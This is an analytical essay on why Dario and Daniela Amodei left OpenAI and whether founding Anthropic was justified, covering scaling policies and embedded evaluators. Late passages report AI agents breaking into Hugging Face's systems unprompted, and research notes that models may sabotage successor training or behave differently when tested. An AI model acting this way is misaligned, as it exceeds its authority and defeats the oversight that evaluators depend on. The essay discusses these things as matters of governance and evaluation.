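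On the reported terms, OpenAI could still have decided on its own to stop competing. It could no longer guarantee that it would merge with the safer lab, because Microsoft stood to lose from the merger and could refuse. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause and the cap on returns among the safeguards in the company's structure in 2023. The principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 no longer include a promise to step aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

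The timing fits Klepper and Thompson's prediction that people are more likely to leave and found rivals around the time an outside company takes over. Microsoft bought only a stake, but its investment again raised the question of what OpenAI was for. Dario disliked the turn towards commerce and thought it broke the founders' promise that OpenAI would not need to make a financial return.

### A promotion, then open hostility

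Dario asked to be promoted to vice president of research in 2019 and got the job. In an email that November, Altman told the board that Dario would report directly to him and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Altman added that Dario had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in", which suggests Altman thought Dario had been disparaging his colleagues' work.

A few months later Altman called Dario and Daniela into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another senior executive, so Daniela called her in, and she said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it. Daniela and Dario started shouting at him.

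By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing. In his review, Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her own way. He had shown it to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela answered it point by point, and the argument grew so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

Roose describes other incidents from 2020. When OpenAI was testing GPT-3 privately with selected customers, Dario asked Altman for the list of those approved and later said he had found a second, longer list that Altman had not mentioned. Altman also offered early access to the rapper Kanye West, who was behaving erratically at the time, and Clark stopped it.

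Some colleagues found Dario's group hard to work with too. By 2020 he and Daniela had gathered an inner circle with private Slack channels. Former colleagues told Roose that Dario would end arguments by saying OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right, and that appeals to safety infuriated the other teams. So Altman was right that a faction existed, though this does not show that it organised complaints to the board. One of Anthropic's founders has since praised the company's written safety rules, partly for stopping people from using the word "safety" to derail decisions.

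### The last negotiation

In 2019 Dario considered moving to DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who worked with him on how models improve with scale, suggested they take the safety-minded people and start a company instead. By late 2020 seven people had agreed. They used a secret Slack channel they called "BATNA" (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) to discuss which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they would need.

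In Hagey's account, Altman visited Dario at home and tried to persuade him to stay. Dario insisted on reporting to the board instead of Altman and said he could not work with Brockman. Roose describes another condition, that the safety team could veto new products. According to 龙, Dario expected Altman to refuse most of his conditions and hoped the pressure would lead to a compromise.

As long as he reported to Altman, Altman could overrule him, cut his team's computing budget or replace him, and could largely decide what the directors heard about research. If he had reported to the board, he and Altman would have been equals, and only the board could have dismissed him. The directors would have decided any dispute over a release or a budget that the two could not settle. He could also have told the directors directly when he thought Altman was misleading them.

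The board was not neutral, however, because Altman and Brockman both sat on it, as did Karnofsky, who was by then Dario's brother-in-law. Whatever he thought about safety, Altman also had a good reason to refuse. Most of OpenAI's work was research, and a chief executive who did not control research would have been left with fundraising and sales. With the veto as well, Dario's side would have controlled what the company could sell. And Brockman would have had to leave the lab he co-founded, or at least stay away from its most important work.

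In Klepper and Thompson's model, a dissenter with more influence has less reason to leave, and these terms would have given Dario much more influence. By Gehlbach's reasoning, he could also make a strong threat to leave, since the group included leading contributors to GPT-3. When he announced the resignations, staff asked each other who would train GPT-4. Altman apparently still thought that sharing control would be worse than losing the group. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so it was able to replace them, though nobody can say how much time it lost.

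Once it was clear that Altman would not agree, the group hired lawyers and negotiated terms for leaving, which they called "The Divorce". Daniela led the talks. The group could recruit people from OpenAI for a few weeks, after which neither side would hire from the other for a year. They could take some internal research documents. Both sides agreed not to disparage each other in public.

The departures were announced at the staff meeting in December. Clark had just typed "I love you all" into the meeting's chat when OpenAI removed the seven from the call, closed their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops. A few hours later they held their first video call as a new organisation, which they had considered naming Sparrow Systems. Several more OpenAI employees joined them within weeks.

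In his final weeks at OpenAI, Dario wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling useful products, including AGI. A "public-good" company does safety research and tries to deal with AGI's dangers and opportunities more broadly. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. Hagey doesn't say whether the percentages referred to money, staff or priorities, so readers can't use them to check whether Anthropic has kept to the mix. But the memo shows that he didn't object to selling AI as such and expected his own lab to do some of it.

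### How much was about safety

The founders' public explanations are mild. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI* reports Dario saying that they had their own vision and that he doubted OpenAI's commitment to building AI the right way. Daniela told Stanford students, in a podcast episode co-hosted by McDowell (2026), that they were "running towards something". In his private notes, Dario wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." The agreement not to disparage OpenAI may partly explain why the founders were more restrained in public.

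According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, Hagey found plenty of evidence that safety mattered, as well as personal slights, power struggles and a persistent feeling of being overlooked. Roose said in CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* that he considers Dario's fear of AI sincere, not a marketing stunt. The 2017 email and the demand about the Microsoft deal support Roose's view, because Dario raised both objections while he still expected to stay at OpenAI and had no competing product to sell.

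Wounded pride alone doesn't explain the split well. In November 2019 Dario got the title, the publicity and the direct line to Altman he had wanted, but within months they were shouting at each other. His grievances over credit also wouldn't have persuaded about a dozen other people to give up good jobs.

Distrust explains more. Dario's complaints about the two promises, the Microsoft term and the customer list were all about whether Altman had told him the truth. Someone who disagrees with an honest boss about risk can ask for a rule and expect him to follow it. Dario no longer expected that, and the veto and the direct line to the board would both have spared him from relying on Altman's word. But this explanation depends heavily on the memories and notes of people who left, and Altman's answers to several of the accusations are much less detailed.

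It is also hard to separate concern for safety from a wish for power. If Dario believed that careless people would mishandle AGI, taking control from them was a safety measure. The same behaviour could look like ambition to Brockman, and some OpenAI employees still privately describe the Amodeis as hungry for power. Brockman and Sutskever had drawn a similar conclusion about Musk in 2017, when he said he needed control of OpenAI only at the start.

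Distrust of Altman and Brockman looks like the main cause. The founders' beliefs about AI explain why they would not keep working for bosses they didn't trust, as plenty of people do. The rivalry over credit probably made the quarrel harder to resolve, and may have made Dario quicker to assume that Altman was lying.

### Why they founded a company

In a conversation that Anthropic published, one founder recalls joining OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where one could concentrate on safety, and being reluctant to leave. The founder was not sure that more AI labs would be good for the world, and argued "for a long time" that the group should set up a nonprofit that did only safety research. Paul Christiano, another OpenAI safety researcher, did roughly that when he left in 2021.

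The reluctant founder relented after "confronting the constraints", chiefly money. In a founding document from 2021, Dario imagined a lab of about 50 people and estimated that AGI would cost around $10 billion to build. To raise that much, a nonprofit would have needed more than 250 donors to each match the $38 million Musk had given OpenAI. It could have studied safety on smaller models for far less, but the founders believed their kind of research needed large ones.

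Other founders also say they did not want to start a company. One says they felt it was their duty, and another would never recommend founding one. This is easy to say after the company has succeeded. The founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which makes greed a less likely motive, but they could give away the money and still keep control of the lab.

Daniela says it took a while to find the right legal form. The founders expected AI to create great economic value and wanted a commercial company committed to pursuing it responsibly, so they incorporated as a public benefit corporation. Such a company's duty to a public purpose protects its directors legally if they delay a profitable model or turn down an investor's terms. But the law lets directors decide how to weigh that purpose against profit, so those who accept the investor's terms can still claim to have balanced the two.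 Owners can also abandon the status, as xAI's did.

Anthropic later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. The trust addresses a weakness of the public benefit corporation, whose shareholders normally choose the directors who balance profit against the public benefit. If an investor asked Anthropic for the sort of veto that Microsoft reportedly obtained in 2019, directors chosen by the trust would find it easier to refuse, because the people who elected them would gain nothing from the investment. They might still agree if the company could not pay for its next model without the money.

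On paper, OpenAI had stricter protections when the founders left. A nonprofit controlled the company, investors' returns had a cap, and the charter put humanity first. The founders had seen how little these protections helped them in a dispute with the chief executive, and at Anthropic they relied at least as much on choosing the right people as on formal protections. Several of them had known each other for more than a decade, and Daniela says that she or Dario had managed each of the others at OpenAI. One founder describes an early lesson as "make less promises and keep more of them".

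The seven friends' confidence in one another does not protect a later employee who disagrees with all of them. That employee would need directors willing to overrule the founders, but the directors the trust elects still depend on the founders for much of what they know about the company.

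## The argument for a separate company, premise by premise

Dario Amodei has explained his departure from OpenAI several times since 2023. At first he talked mostly about ideas, and later about the honesty of the people he had worked for.

In the earliest of these accounts, Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei described a group inside OpenAI who held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues. They thought models would keep improving as companies used more computing power to train them. They also thought that scale would not give a model good values, so it needed separate safety work. He said the group's members trusted each other and wanted to work together, and he did not complain about OpenAI's leaders.

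In a November 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei denied that the group left because it disliked the Microsoft deal or opposed selling AI, and noted that he had helped commercialise GPT-3. He said the disagreement was about how to do these things, and whether safety was more than a line that helped with recruiting. He called it "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision, and said that people with their own vision should go off with others they trust and carry it out. He acknowledged that the other side might be dishonest, but would not say whether it was.

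In July 2025, Amodei told Alex Kantrowitz, host of the Big Technology Podcast, that his previous employers' talk of doing good had often served as a recruiting story, and that he had come to see it as insincere (The Singju Post, 2025). In June 2026, he told Emily Chang of Bloomberg that he had had valid disagreements with OpenAI about safety, but that these alone were "not sufficient to leave". He said it was so hard to stay because he felt that people were dishonest and did not hold the values they professed (*Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

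These accounts don't contradict each other, because a person can share two beliefs with his friends, want to act on them and also distrust his boss. His distrust became public late, but his notes from the time suggest he did not invent it afterwards. Even his denial about Microsoft fits, if his concern was whether Altman had told him the truth about the terms.

But the accounts imply different advice for a researcher whose boss is honest but whose vision differs from his. Under the 2024 version she should leave, while under the 2026 version she should stay and argue, as Amodei says his own employees do with him. The later version is easier to defend, because under the earlier one everyone at Anthropic who seriously disagreed with Amodei ought to found another lab. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because it depends on Amodei's judgement of Altman's character, and by 2026 he was competing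 with Altman for customers and investors.

### The six premises

Amodei has not laid out his case as a formal argument, but his statements can be put together into one:

1. Arguing with leaders who have a different vision rarely changes it.
2. Concessions from a leader one distrusts are unreliable.
3. A group of people who trust each other can build a lab at the frontier.
4. If that lab succeeds, other labs will copy its safety practices.
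5. Copying changes those labs more than a subordinate's arguments would.
6. The harm from adding one more competitor is smaller than the gain.

Premises 1 and 2 would justify leaving OpenAI for almost any other job. Founding a competitor needs the other four as well.

### Arguing with the boss

Kantrowitz raised the obvious objection to leaving. Amodei had led the GPT-3 project and for a time had about half of OpenAI's computing power, so he seemed well placed to make its models safe. Amodei answered that training a model does not let you decide when to release it, how to govern the company, how to treat its staff or what to tell the public. He had also found that safety and capability were hard to work on separately. He concluded that the useful decisions were the organisation's, about what to release and what to study internally first.

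This is a good reason to want the top job, but it doesn't show that arguing fails. Amodei won some arguments at OpenAI, including those over Brockman's role in the language models and over the merge-and-assist clause. But each win settled only one decision, and Altman was still in charge afterward, so Amodei would have had to win the next argument too.

Amodei's account of how Anthropic influences other labs also depends on people there arguing with their bosses. Anthropic was the first lab to publish a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a set of rules that require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Amodei told Kantrowitz that some people at other companies were already trying to get similar policies adopted. Anthropic's example "gave those people permission", because they could now tell their leaders that a competitor was doing it.

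So premise 1 is too strong. Arguments from inside can work, at least when the person making them can point to a rival. This makes Hirschman's worry about departures more pressing, because if a lab's most safety-minded people have all resigned, nobody is left to cite Anthropic as an example. The best reply is that only about a dozen people went with the founders, OpenAI kept hiring, and a good outside example could make each remaining advocate more persuasive. I expect such an example to help only if some of those advocates are senior enough for the chief executive to listen to them.

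### Trust inside the company, accountability outside it

Premise 2 holds for promises, but not for formal powers such as the release veto and the direct line to the board that Amodei reportedly asked for. Those powers would have bound even a dishonest chief executive, but Altman refused them.

People outside Anthropic have the same problem trusting Amodei that he had trusting Altman. Its founders had grounds to trust one another, but the public has never worked with any of them. Amodei admitted much of this in the 2024 interview, saying that nobody can trust AI companies to keep to their voluntary plans on their own. He liked to think that Anthropic would keep to its RSP, and he noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a check on the company. But he said that without someone watching over the industry, "us" included, there was no guarantee it would do the right thing.

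A year later, Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman to make such decisions. Fortune reported that he answered, "No one." Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting the industry police itself, not least because Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei warns about.

Amodei responds that he wants outsiders to have more power over his company. He has asked for regulation since at least 2023. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, people from independent organisations who get roughly an employee's access and can report on whether the company keeps its commitments. This is the right kind of remedy because nobody would have to take his word, but so far it looks incomplete. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary on Amodei's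 November essay, thezvi complains that the labs have let evaluators in without giving them everything an employee would see, partly because the labs have intellectual property to hide.

None of these checks requires a new lab, since a law could put evaluators inside OpenAI whether or not Anthropic existed. Founding Anthropic gave its founders leaders they trusted, but it also added another set of leaders for everyone else to monitor, though Anthropic's leaders have been asking for supervision.

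### Getting to the frontier

Anthropic reached the frontier. Amodei told Kantrowitz that three years earlier it had raised only hundreds of millions of dollars, when OpenAI already had $13 billion from Microsoft. He had told investors that Anthropic could do for $100 million what others did for $1 billion. By his figures, revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to an annual rate of around $4.5 billion by mid-2025. In June 2026 he said that Anthropic had become the AI company with the highest revenue and valuation.

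But the founders had to decide in 2020, and we can't infer their chances then from the result. "We didn’t have any idea about how we would make money," Amodei says in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025). The group also included several of the people who had built GPT-3, an advantage very few dissidents at any lab could match. Premise 3 was a reasonable bet for these founders, but it is poor general advice.

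Amodei has given two reasons why a safety-focused lab needs to be at the frontier. In written testimony to the Senate, Amodei (2023) argued that the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a lab needs advanced models to develop those protections. The second reason is that a lab needs to be at the frontier to influence its competitors, who can ignore a small lab that takes none of their staff or customers.

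A lab that needs this much money can lose its principles while raising it. Amodei told Chang that he had seen other companies choose business models that conflicted with their values, and that such companies end up betraying their values or becoming irrelevant. Anthropic therefore sold mainly to businesses. It thought consumer products reward whatever keeps people on a screen, whereas business customers want a supplier they can rely on for years. Selling to businesses removes some conflicts between safety and revenue, but not the most important one, because business customers also want the most capable model as soon as possible.

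### How good practices are supposed to spread

Amodei's theory, which he calls the race to the top, is that companies copy each other's good safety practices because those practices win staff, customers or public approval. He means it to counteract the race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), his second essay on slowing AI development, he adds that "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

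The process Amodei describes begins with hiring. When a researcher with offers from several labs picks Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks her to tell the other labs why she turned them down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other labs become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

Amodei's favourite example is interpretability, research into what happens inside an AI model. Anthropic funded this research for years before it had any commercial use, and published the results. Other labs then set up their own teams. Anthropic lost a recruiting advantage and had to find something new to be good at. Amodei counts this as a success because he thinks it does not matter which company wins as long as all of them compete to behave well.

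Thezvi points out that recruits' stated reasons for choosing a lab are unreliable. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of, so a rival may hear that a recruit chose Anthropic for one of its practices when the real reason was salary. Thezvi thinks the effects are usually good anyway. A rival might also copy the appearance of a practice without the substance. Amodei replies that researchers are sophisticated and look at the substance. That is plausible for interpretability, where they can read the papers, but an applicant can't easily judge how well a lab guards its models against theft.

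Cost is the bigger problem. A company will copy a practice if the staff, customers and approval it gains are worth more than the practice costs. An interpretability team requires some spending on salaries and computing time, but holding back a model for months can cost a large part of a year's sales. Attracting more job applicants is unlikely to make up for that loss.

Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 shows how far one company will go by itself. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and plans to move more than 100 others. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model in research to make the next generation more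 capable. Amodei wants a law requiring the whole industry to wait about 60 to 90 days.

The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 is what one would expect if the race to the top spreads practices that are easy to adopt but not those that are hard to adopt. Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had made a similar distinction. Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but limits on the pace of progress needed coordination across the industry and then between governments. Altman promised to accept evaluators too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that he and Musk welcomed the idea of slowing down, but neither fully endorsed the plan.

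The best reply to the objection about cost is that safety is sometimes profitable. Kahn reports that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win large business customers, who presumably dislike unpredictable software. But Amodei also says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off customers in China, and that it hurt itself commercially by withholding its Mythos model over the risk of cyberattacks. These losses are evidence that the company is sincere, but they also show rivals that such practices lose money, so the theory needs some other reason for rivals to adopt them.

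### An experiment without a control group

Premise 5 is that setting an example changes other companies more than arguing inside one does. In the 2024 interview Amodei said it was much more productive to "do a clean experiment" than to try to make someone else's vision look like yours. The new company shows its way of working, and the others can ignore it, reject it or become more like it. He thought this would be a far more compelling way to change their behaviour than arguing with a boss, especially if the new company did better than they did.

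The effect of Anthropic's safety practices is hard to isolate because the company also differs from OpenAI in its founders, investors, customers and starting date. If Anthropic earns more, a competitor might credit its coding tools for businesses rather than its safety practices. No one can observe what OpenAI would have become if Amodei and his friends had stayed for another five years. When a rival adopts one of Anthropic's practices, it may be copying Anthropic or responding to a new law, a frightening accident or its own employees.

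Amodei's case is easier to defend if the new company only has to show that something is possible. Suppose an executive believes that any lab which tests its models thoroughly will go out of business. A single thorough lab that stays in business proves him wrong, with no need for a control group. Amodei could not have supplied that example by writing memos at OpenAI, and this is the most convincing part of his case for founding a company. But the example only shows that a careful lab can survive. Whether seeing it changes other labs more than good people inside them would is an empirical question, and it is much harder to answer without an OpenAI that Amodei never left to compare against.

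### When most of the industry is careful

Amodei added to the theory in 2026, when he told Chang that some people in the industry do not do the right thing on their own. He said the trustworthy companies should therefore work together so that the untrustworthy ones have to adopt the same standards. If most of the industry behaves well, he said, the rest can do little except "come along".

Pressure from a majority works differently from imitation. A company that imitates Anthropic wants something it has seen there, such as better recruits, and one good example may be enough, whereas a company under pressure may dislike the practice and adopt it only to avoid looking bad. Amodei says he often sees companies do the right thing grudgingly while pretending to do something different. The pressure depends on how many companies have adopted the practice. The others can explain away one careful lab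 out of five as an oddity, but journalists and customers will ask the fifth lab why it doesn't let in outside evaluators if the other four do.

The claim is in tension with his argument in 2024 that, for some dangers, it does not matter if three companies out of five are safe when the other two are not. The statements can be reconciled, since the later one describes how the two unsafe companies might change and the earlier one describes the danger until they do. But in 2024 he wanted the law to change them, by making the whole industry do what most of it had already called important, whereas in the conversation with Chang he relies on reputation.

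Reputation seems too weak to make companies adopt the expensive practices. An owner who enjoys defying his critics, or whose users don't care, can hold out for a long time. And if the careful labs agree to train or release more slowly, they may break competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that cooperation could prevent a race to the bottom, but that labs worry about antitrust scrutiny. According to an article in Lawfare, this problem is most serious for a coordinated pause. Amodei agrees that some kinds of coordination will need government support. He told Good Morning America that every relevant developer, including America's adversaries, would have to agree to a pause, and that others would have to be able to verify it.

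The majority argument also gives only limited support for founding a lab. If two of four labs are careful, a careful newcomer makes it three out of five, which is a majority. If only one of the four is careful, the newcomer makes it two out of five, and most labs are still careless. Amodei's example of a trustworthy competitor is Demis Hassabis, who never left Google. A researcher who wanted to strengthen the trustworthy side in 2020 could have joined him at DeepMind, as Amodei had considered doing the year before.

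### The cost of one more competitor

Amodei acknowledges that his company speeds up AI development. He writes in the November essay that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more power to raise the others' standards, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly for six years, but that its record validates the strategy. He rightly judges the strategy by whether the overall risk from AI is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist.

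Amodei adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Thezvi responds that if Anthropic could set a good example from second place, then competing for the lead gains it some extra influence but makes everyone race harder towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Thezvi also thinks Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate, in which case getting other labs to copy them would do much less good than Amodei supposes.

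One common defence is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway. Amodei argued in 2023 that if the United States gave up the technology, it would hand the power to adversaries who do not share its values, and he still says that authoritarian states must not develop it first. This is a reason to have a strong American lab, but it doesn't explain why the country needed a third when it already had at least two in 2020, OpenAI and Google.

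A better defence is that the existing labs were going to scale up their models regardless, so the newcomer made larger models arrive only slightly sooner. If so, even a modest improvement in all the labs' conduct could outweigh the harm. Amodei told Chang that he puts the chance of civilisational collapse at 10% to 25% and believes that Anthropic lowers it more than it raises it. That is his opinion about the balance of two large, opposing effects, and he has every reason to hope that Anthropic's net effect is good.

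### A worked example

A small calculation with entirely invented numbers shows which of these judgements matter most. One unit of value is the good done by making one existing lab careful.

- Staying is worth *p*, the chance that the researchers persuade their employer.
- Founding is worth *s* × *q* × *n* − *a* − *l*.
- *s* is the chance that the new lab reaches the frontier, *q* the chance that each rival then copies its practices, and *n* the number of rivals, including the old employer.
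- *a* is the harm from speeding up the race.
- *l* is the influence lost inside the old employer. Because *p* already covers what the founders could have achieved there, *l* should count only the damage to the colleagues they leave behind.

Suppose *p* is 0.2, *s* is 0.5, *q* is 0.3 and *n* is 3. The expected gain from copying is 0.5 × 0.3 × 3, or 0.45, and staying is worth 0.2. To think founding is better, the founders have to believe that the harm from a faster race (*a*) and from weakening their colleagues (*l*) adds up to less than 0.25, a quarter of the good of reforming one lab.

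The result is very sensitive to *q*. If the chance of copying is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the gain falls to 0.15 and staying is better even if the new lab does no harm. The chance is probably closer to 0.1 for practices that reduce sales.

The new lab's own good conduct does not count as a benefit of founding it, because if the founders had stayed at their old company, the lab would not exist and could not release a dangerous model. If the lab is less than perfectly careful, the risk from its models counts against founding it. Its safety discoveries count as a benefit only once other labs use them.

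Displacing a less careful lab would change the calculation. Suppose that, if the newcomer succeeds, there is a 20% chance that it takes enough customers from one careless rival to make that rival stop training frontier models. Removing the rival is worth as much as reforming it, so the expected gain from that rival rises from 0.3 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.44. The founders could then accept a combined harm of up to 0.32. But a rival that is losing customers may instead cut its testing to catch up, which would count toward *a*.

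The formula also undervalues staying, because it assumes that only a new lab can set an example. If the researchers persuaded their employer, its two competitors might copy it too. If each has the same 30% chance of doing so, staying is worth 0.2 × 1.6, or 0.32, and the harm that founders can accept drops from 0.25 to 0.13. Amodei could answer that nobody copies a lab whose leaders are insincere, but then his case depends here, too, on his opinion of Altman.

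Adding up reformed labs makes sense if each one reduces the danger a little. But one or two careless companies are enough to cause the dangers Amodei had in mind in 2024, so the relevant figure is the chance that every rival reforms. If the three decide independently, that chance is 0.5 × 0.3³, or about 1.4%. If instead the last lab always follows once two have copied the newcomer, making three careful labs out of four, the chance rises to about 11%. Nearly all of that 11% depends on this assumption about the last lab.

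## Whether other labs copied Anthropic

The case for founding a careful lab depends heavily on how often its rivals copy it, and Dario Amodei thinks they often do. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025, he said the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP). He added that Anthropic sometimes follows them.

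A lab that adopts a practice after Anthropic may have copied it, but it may also have been planning the same thing already, or both labs may have been responding to the same government. Copying is more likely if the two versions share details that the second lab could easily have chosen differently, if people at that lab say they got the idea from Anthropic, and if nothing else at the time would have led it to adopt the practice. Timing can rule out copying but can't prove it. Testimony from the adopters would be the best evidence, but executives seldom like to credit a competitor, so their silence is only weak evidence against copying.

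### How scaling policies spread

Anthropic published its RSP in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI safety levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic tests models as they become more capable and must add stronger safeguards when one reaches the next level. At level 3, for example, a model could let an unskilled person do work on biological weapons that would otherwise take something like a PhD in virology. Amodei said that such a model, without safeguards, could raise the number of people able to do this work from tens of thousands to tens of millions. Anthropic would therefore have to make the model refuse to help with it and protect the model from theft.

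OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish similar policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs only around that deadline. More companies had joined the commitments by the Paris summit. Anthropic welcomed the commitments and pointed out that its own policy had been the first.

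So Amodei's "few months" is right for OpenAI, generous for Google DeepMind and wrong for Meta, which took nearly a year and a half.

The policies share a basic design in which each lab names a few severe dangers, tests its models for them, sets thresholds in advance and attaches safeguards to each threshold. The details differ more than they probably would if the labs had worked from Anthropic's text. OpenAI scored each danger separately, from low to critical, and its list included persuasion, which Anthropic's did not. Google DeepMind set its own "critical capability levels" for each kind of danger.

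At first the other labs copied the most demanding part, the promise to stop. OpenAI said it would not develop a model further if the risk stayed critical after safeguards. The companies at Seoul promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, ran or chose its own tests, and could rewrite its policy whenever it liked. Anthropic's policy had the same weakness, so the other labs did not introduce it.

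The promise to stop has since weakened. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to hold back even if others did not. OpenAI moved first, but a likelier explanation than copying is that both companies made the promise when their models were far from the thresholds and found it harder to keep as the models got closer.

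That also helps to explain why the policies spread so easily. A scaling policy requires little until a model becomes dangerous, so even an executive who expects slow progress can agree to it. In a conversation Anthropic published, the founder in charge of computing power says this made the RSP useful with outside partners who doubted that AI would soon become dangerous, because they could accept strict measures they did not expect to need for a long time. Another founder recalls explaining the policy to senators, who thought it sounded completely normal. They asked whether other companies really didn't do the same, which would have been an awkward question for a lab without such a policy.

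### Who else wanted the policies

The Anthropic founders' account of the RSP's origin complicates the idea that other labs copied Anthropic. One founder says he first discussed it in late 2022 with Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI the year before without founding a rival lab. They began with a single limit at which a company would stop making models larger until it had solved certain safety problems. Setting one limit and then lifting it seemed strange, so they moved to a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and safeguards.

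They then decided that an outsider should design the scheme, because other companies would be less likely to adopt a competitor's rules. Christiano designed it while Anthropic worked on its own drafts, and Anthropic announced its policy within a month or two of his announcing the concept. The evaluation team at his organisation later became METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

In this case, the founders did not trust one lab's example to persuade the industry, because they expected rivalry to make imitation less likely. Amodei's race to the top requires the opposite. But Christiano had no frontier models to apply the rules to, so he needed a lab to adopt them first. Anthropic's existence made that easy. An older lab might also have agreed, since OpenAI published a similar policy only three months later, although by then it could look at Anthropic's.

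Governments were asking for much the same thing. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety testing. Before its AI summit that November, the British government asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies, and in late October it issued a list of good practices that began with "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI therefore had a reason to write a policy regardless of what Anthropic had done.

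The British list came out a month after Anthropic's RSP, so the officials who wrote it could see that at least one lab considered such a policy workable. Anthropic may therefore have influenced its rivals through officials, who asked the whole industry for something one company was already doing. That would be real influence, but Amodei's theory is about companies competing for staff, customers and public approval, and influence through officials doesn't depend on that competition.

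The dates suggest that government pressure influenced the later adopters more than Anthropic's example did. Meta had the same chance as OpenAI to read Anthropic's policy in 2023, but it published its own only when the deadline it had accepted at Seoul arrived. OpenAI and Google DeepMind acted before they had any such deadline, and both had staff who already worried about severe risks. Amodei has said that Anthropic's policy helped such people persuade their leaders. His claim is plausible, but it is second-hand and favors his own company. Anthropic probably led other labs to publish policies sooner and made those policies more alike, but some would probably have appeared without it.

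### The promise to let outsiders in

A more recent example is Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, which its main rival answered the same day. Amodei made the commitment on 12 September 2026, in the essay that called for slower AI development. These outsiders would check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. He also asked governments to require other labs to do the same, so he was not relying only on voluntary imitation.

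Evaluators had usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is too late. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Some risks depend on how well the company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone won't reveal. And a model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

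In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Sam Altman replied to Amodei that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is better evidence of copying than anything in the history of the RSP, because Altman answered within a day, used Amodei's description of the access and credited him by name.

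Even so, there were other causes. Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing for weeks how to pace AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI had also already let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spend six days at the company after the attack on Hugging Face, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported. The visitors had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Amodei cited the same attack as one of his two reasons for writing the essay, so both companies were partly reacting to it.

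In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also each sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, which asked labs for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. METR's bargaining therefore helped shape the terms, as did Amodei's promise.

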